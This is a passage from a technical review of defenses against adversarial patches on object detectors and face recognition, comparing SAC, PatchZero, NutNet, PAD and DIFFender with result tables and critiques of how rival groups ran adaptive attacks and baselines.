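With Faster R-CNN, SAC recovered 56% of the mAP lost to PGD, but only 32% of the loss from DPatch and 17% of the loss from the original adversarial patch. This is consistent with SAC handling PGD patches best because it was trained on them. With DETR, however, it recovered only 16% of the loss from PGD. PGD patches can evidently be much harder for SAC when they target a different detector. Liu and colleagues' successful transfer from Faster R-CNN to SSD is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that SAC works across detectors.

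Even a perfect mask would not bring the score to 100%, because each patch hides part of an object. This overlap makes SAC look worse here than in its developers' tests, where the patch was placed at random.

*Embodied Active Defense* reports similarly small gains for retrained copies of SAC and PatchZero. The test used a Mask R-CNN detector in 360 simulated driving scenes with patches on billboards. A 150-step attack on the detector lowered mAP from 46.6% to 30.6%. SAC raised it to 33.3% and PatchZero to 33.2%. The two segmenters have different architectures but were trained on the same kind of patch, so the training data may have limited their gains.

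### Patches optimized to evade the segmenter

NutNet's developers ran one adaptive attack on SAC, optimizing the patch both to hide people from YOLOv3 and to evade SAC's segmenter. They do not report how many steps they used. Average precision fell to 43.7%. They conclude that ordinary segmentation models are not robust enough against adaptive attacks.

The number is weak evidence for that conclusion. Against the ordinary patch, which was made without taking SAC into account, YOLOv3 with SAC had already scored only 45.6% in one version of the test and 48.0% in the other. Knowledge of the segmenter therefore lowered the score by another 2 to 4 points. Most of the drop from the clean score of 96.1% came from SAC's failure to recognize the ordinary patch. An adaptive attacker also had less to gain, since many patches were already getting through.

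Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack from SAC's original paper and found that it easily bypassed the defense. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, that attack had lowered mAP by only about one point more than the downstream-only attack. The results may differ because Zheng and colleagues used different detectors, placed the patches on people, and required each patch to work on many images. It is hard to tell which difference mattered, because they show the adaptive scores only in a chart and don't give the number of steps.

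*Embodied Active Defense* gives more detail, though for face recognition. Its developers trained two versions of each segmenter, one on patches of random noise and one on adversarial patches from EoT, an attack that optimizes a patch over many random transformations. The generator attack uses an image generator to search for patches. In a dodging attack, the attacker tries not to be recognized, and in an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to be taken for someone else. The table gives the attack success rate in percent over 100 pairs of faces, so lower is better.

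| Defense and training patches | Dodging, EoT | Dodging, generator | Dodging, adaptive | Impersonation, EoT | Impersonation, generator | Impersonation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| SAC, noise | 73.2 | 92.8 | 65.2 | 9.1 | 67.7 | 48.0 |
| SAC, adversarial | 78.6 | 79.6 | 85.0 | 3.2 | 18.9 | 51.7 |
| PatchZero, noise | 8.0 | 58.4 | 88.9 | 5.2 | 59.4 | 89.8 |
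| PatchZero, adversarial | 6.2 | 14.3 | 69.4 | 3.2 | 19.1 | 61.0 |

In PatchZero's results, the trained segmenter handled unfamiliar patches much better than deliberate evasion. Training on adversarial patches cut the generator attack's success rate on dodging from 58.4% to 14.3%, even though none of the training patches came from that attack. But an adaptive attacker still succeeded 69.4% of the time.

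This result would be strong evidence against self-adversarial training if the segmenter had gone through it. The paper labels these versions as adversarially trained, but it describes the patches only as products of the EoT attack and mentions no second stage in which the attack also targets the segmenter. If there was no such stage, the result shows the weakness that PatchZero's second stage is supposed to fix, but not whether that stage fixes it.

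Dodging attacks probably succeed so often against SAC because it falsely masks eyes and noses, which helps an attacker who wants to go unrecognized but usually hinders impersonation. When SAC was trained on adversarial patches, the EoT attack succeeded 78.6% of the time at dodging but only 3.2% at impersonation.

The adaptive attack on SAC was also too weak in some cases. It succeeded at impersonation 48.0% of the time against the version trained on noise, while the generator attack succeeded 67.7% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the defense could use the generator's patches, so their true success rate is at least 67.7%.

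None of these groups tested the same segmenter before and after self-adversarial training, so the only direct comparison is still Liu and colleagues' own ablation. SAC's code is public, so repeating the ablation independently would be fairly easy.

### When a rival runs the baseline

The developers of a new defense benefit when older ones score badly, and this can affect the results even if the developers are honest. They tune their own system for the test but often run the others with default settings, on images and patches those systems weren't adjusted for.

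In Zheng and colleagues' tests, SAC left the clean scores of all eleven detectors unchanged to two decimal places. In NutNet's comparison, it raised YOLOv2's clean score from 84.7% to 88.5% and DETR's from 85.7% to 91.5%. A segmenter that marks almost nothing in clean images can hardly improve a detector that much. A more likely explanation is that the defended and undefended images were prepared differently, for example in how they were resized. If so, the attacked scores in that comparison are also less reliable.

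NutNet also did worse in rivals' tests. Its developers report that it lowers clean performance by only 0.4%, but in *AntiStyler*'s tests with Faster R-CNN, the clean score fell by 7.9 to 9.2 points. Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of DIFFender, another rival, from its paper because the published code was incomplete.

SAC's results also depend on its settings, particularly those for shape completion. With two equal, widely separated patches, the standard completion rule should return an empty mask. Yet when Zheng and colleagues tested SAC on Faster R-CNN with one, two and three patches, it improved the score by 23.7, 24.6 and 24.9 points. The steady gain suggests that they used the version that keeps the segmenter's own mask, or perhaps switched completion off. They don't specify which, so we can't judge the standard rule from their result.

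### Defenses trained without re-optimized patches

Several of these competing methods avoid the computationally intensive process of training a segmenter against an attacker. NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It cuts an image into small blocks, usually 13 by 13 pixels, and reconstructs each one separately. The autoencoder should reproduce clean blocks almost exactly but not patches, so NutNet masks the pixels that are poorly reconstructed.

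An autoencoder trained only on clean images might learn to copy everything, including patches. NutNet's developers therefore paste blocks of random noise into some training images and train the network to output noise for those blocks instead of reconstructing them. Training requires no adversarial patches. The network has about 5,000 parameters, compared with more than a million in SAC's U-Net.

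*PAD* (2024) needs no training. It looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings in meaning or visual texture, and outlines them with a large general-purpose segmentation model. *DIFFender* (2023) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to locate the patch and fill in the area behind it.

The next table compares these defenses on the two tests they share with SAC. The scores from the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues are average precision for people, averaged over detectors and attacks. Those from *AntiStyler* are mAP on COCO, averaged over its three attacks. All attacks target only the detector.

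| Defense | Benchmark, clean | Benchmark, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked | DETR, clean | DETR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | 48.9 | 20.6 | 54.4 | 31.8 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 48.9 | 29.9 | 54.0 | 36.9 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 33.0 | 50.6 | 40.1 |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 40.2 | 28.0 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 27.6 |

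PAD beats SAC under attack in both tests, and NutNet beats it everywhere except with Faster R-CNN. Both score lower than SAC on clean images in every column, by as much as 8.7 points on COCO. DIFFender scores below SAC throughout. A defense therefore doesn't need re-optimized training patches to protect well against attacks designed without accounting for it.

PAD is also very slow, taking 32 seconds per image in the benchmark and 55 in *AntiStyler*'s tests. The evidence conflicts on whether SAC or NutNet is faster. NutNet's developers found that SAC roughly doubled the detector's inference time, while NutNet increased it by about 8%. *AntiStyler* also reports that NutNet is faster, with Faster R-CNN taking 45 milliseconds per image when combined with NutNet and 78 with SAC. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite, with 44 milliseconds for SAC and 71 for NutNet.

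Results for attacks on the defense itself are harder to compare. Zheng and colleagues call PAD relatively robust and SAC vulnerable, but they attacked the two very differently. SAC's U-Net gives an attacker usable gradients, whereas the attack on PAD had no gradient through the segmentation model and could only keep the patch similar to its surroundings. PAD may be harder to evade, or the attack on it may have been weak. Zheng and colleagues also found DIFFender less vulnerable than NutNet and credit the randomness in its diffusion model, although gradient masking may explain the result.

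NutNet's developers tested it with patches optimized both to hide people and to be easy to reconstruct. YOLOv3 still scored at least 76.9% with NutNet. They found that changes that helped hide the person usually made the patch harder to reconstruct. However, they did not pass gradients through NutNet's final mask. They considered this impossible because the mask has thresholds, but a surrogate gradient could have worked around the thresholds.

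The defense in *Embodied Active Defense* did best against adaptive attacks on faces, holding attack success rates to 22.1% for dodging and 8.3% for impersonation. It trains on patches of random pixels, which need no optimization. But it can also turn the camera and combine up to four views, while SAC and PatchZero work from a single image, so its advantage may come from the extra views rather than the training patches. The adaptive attack was also approximate, because computing the gradient through the whole sequence of views would have taken too much memory.
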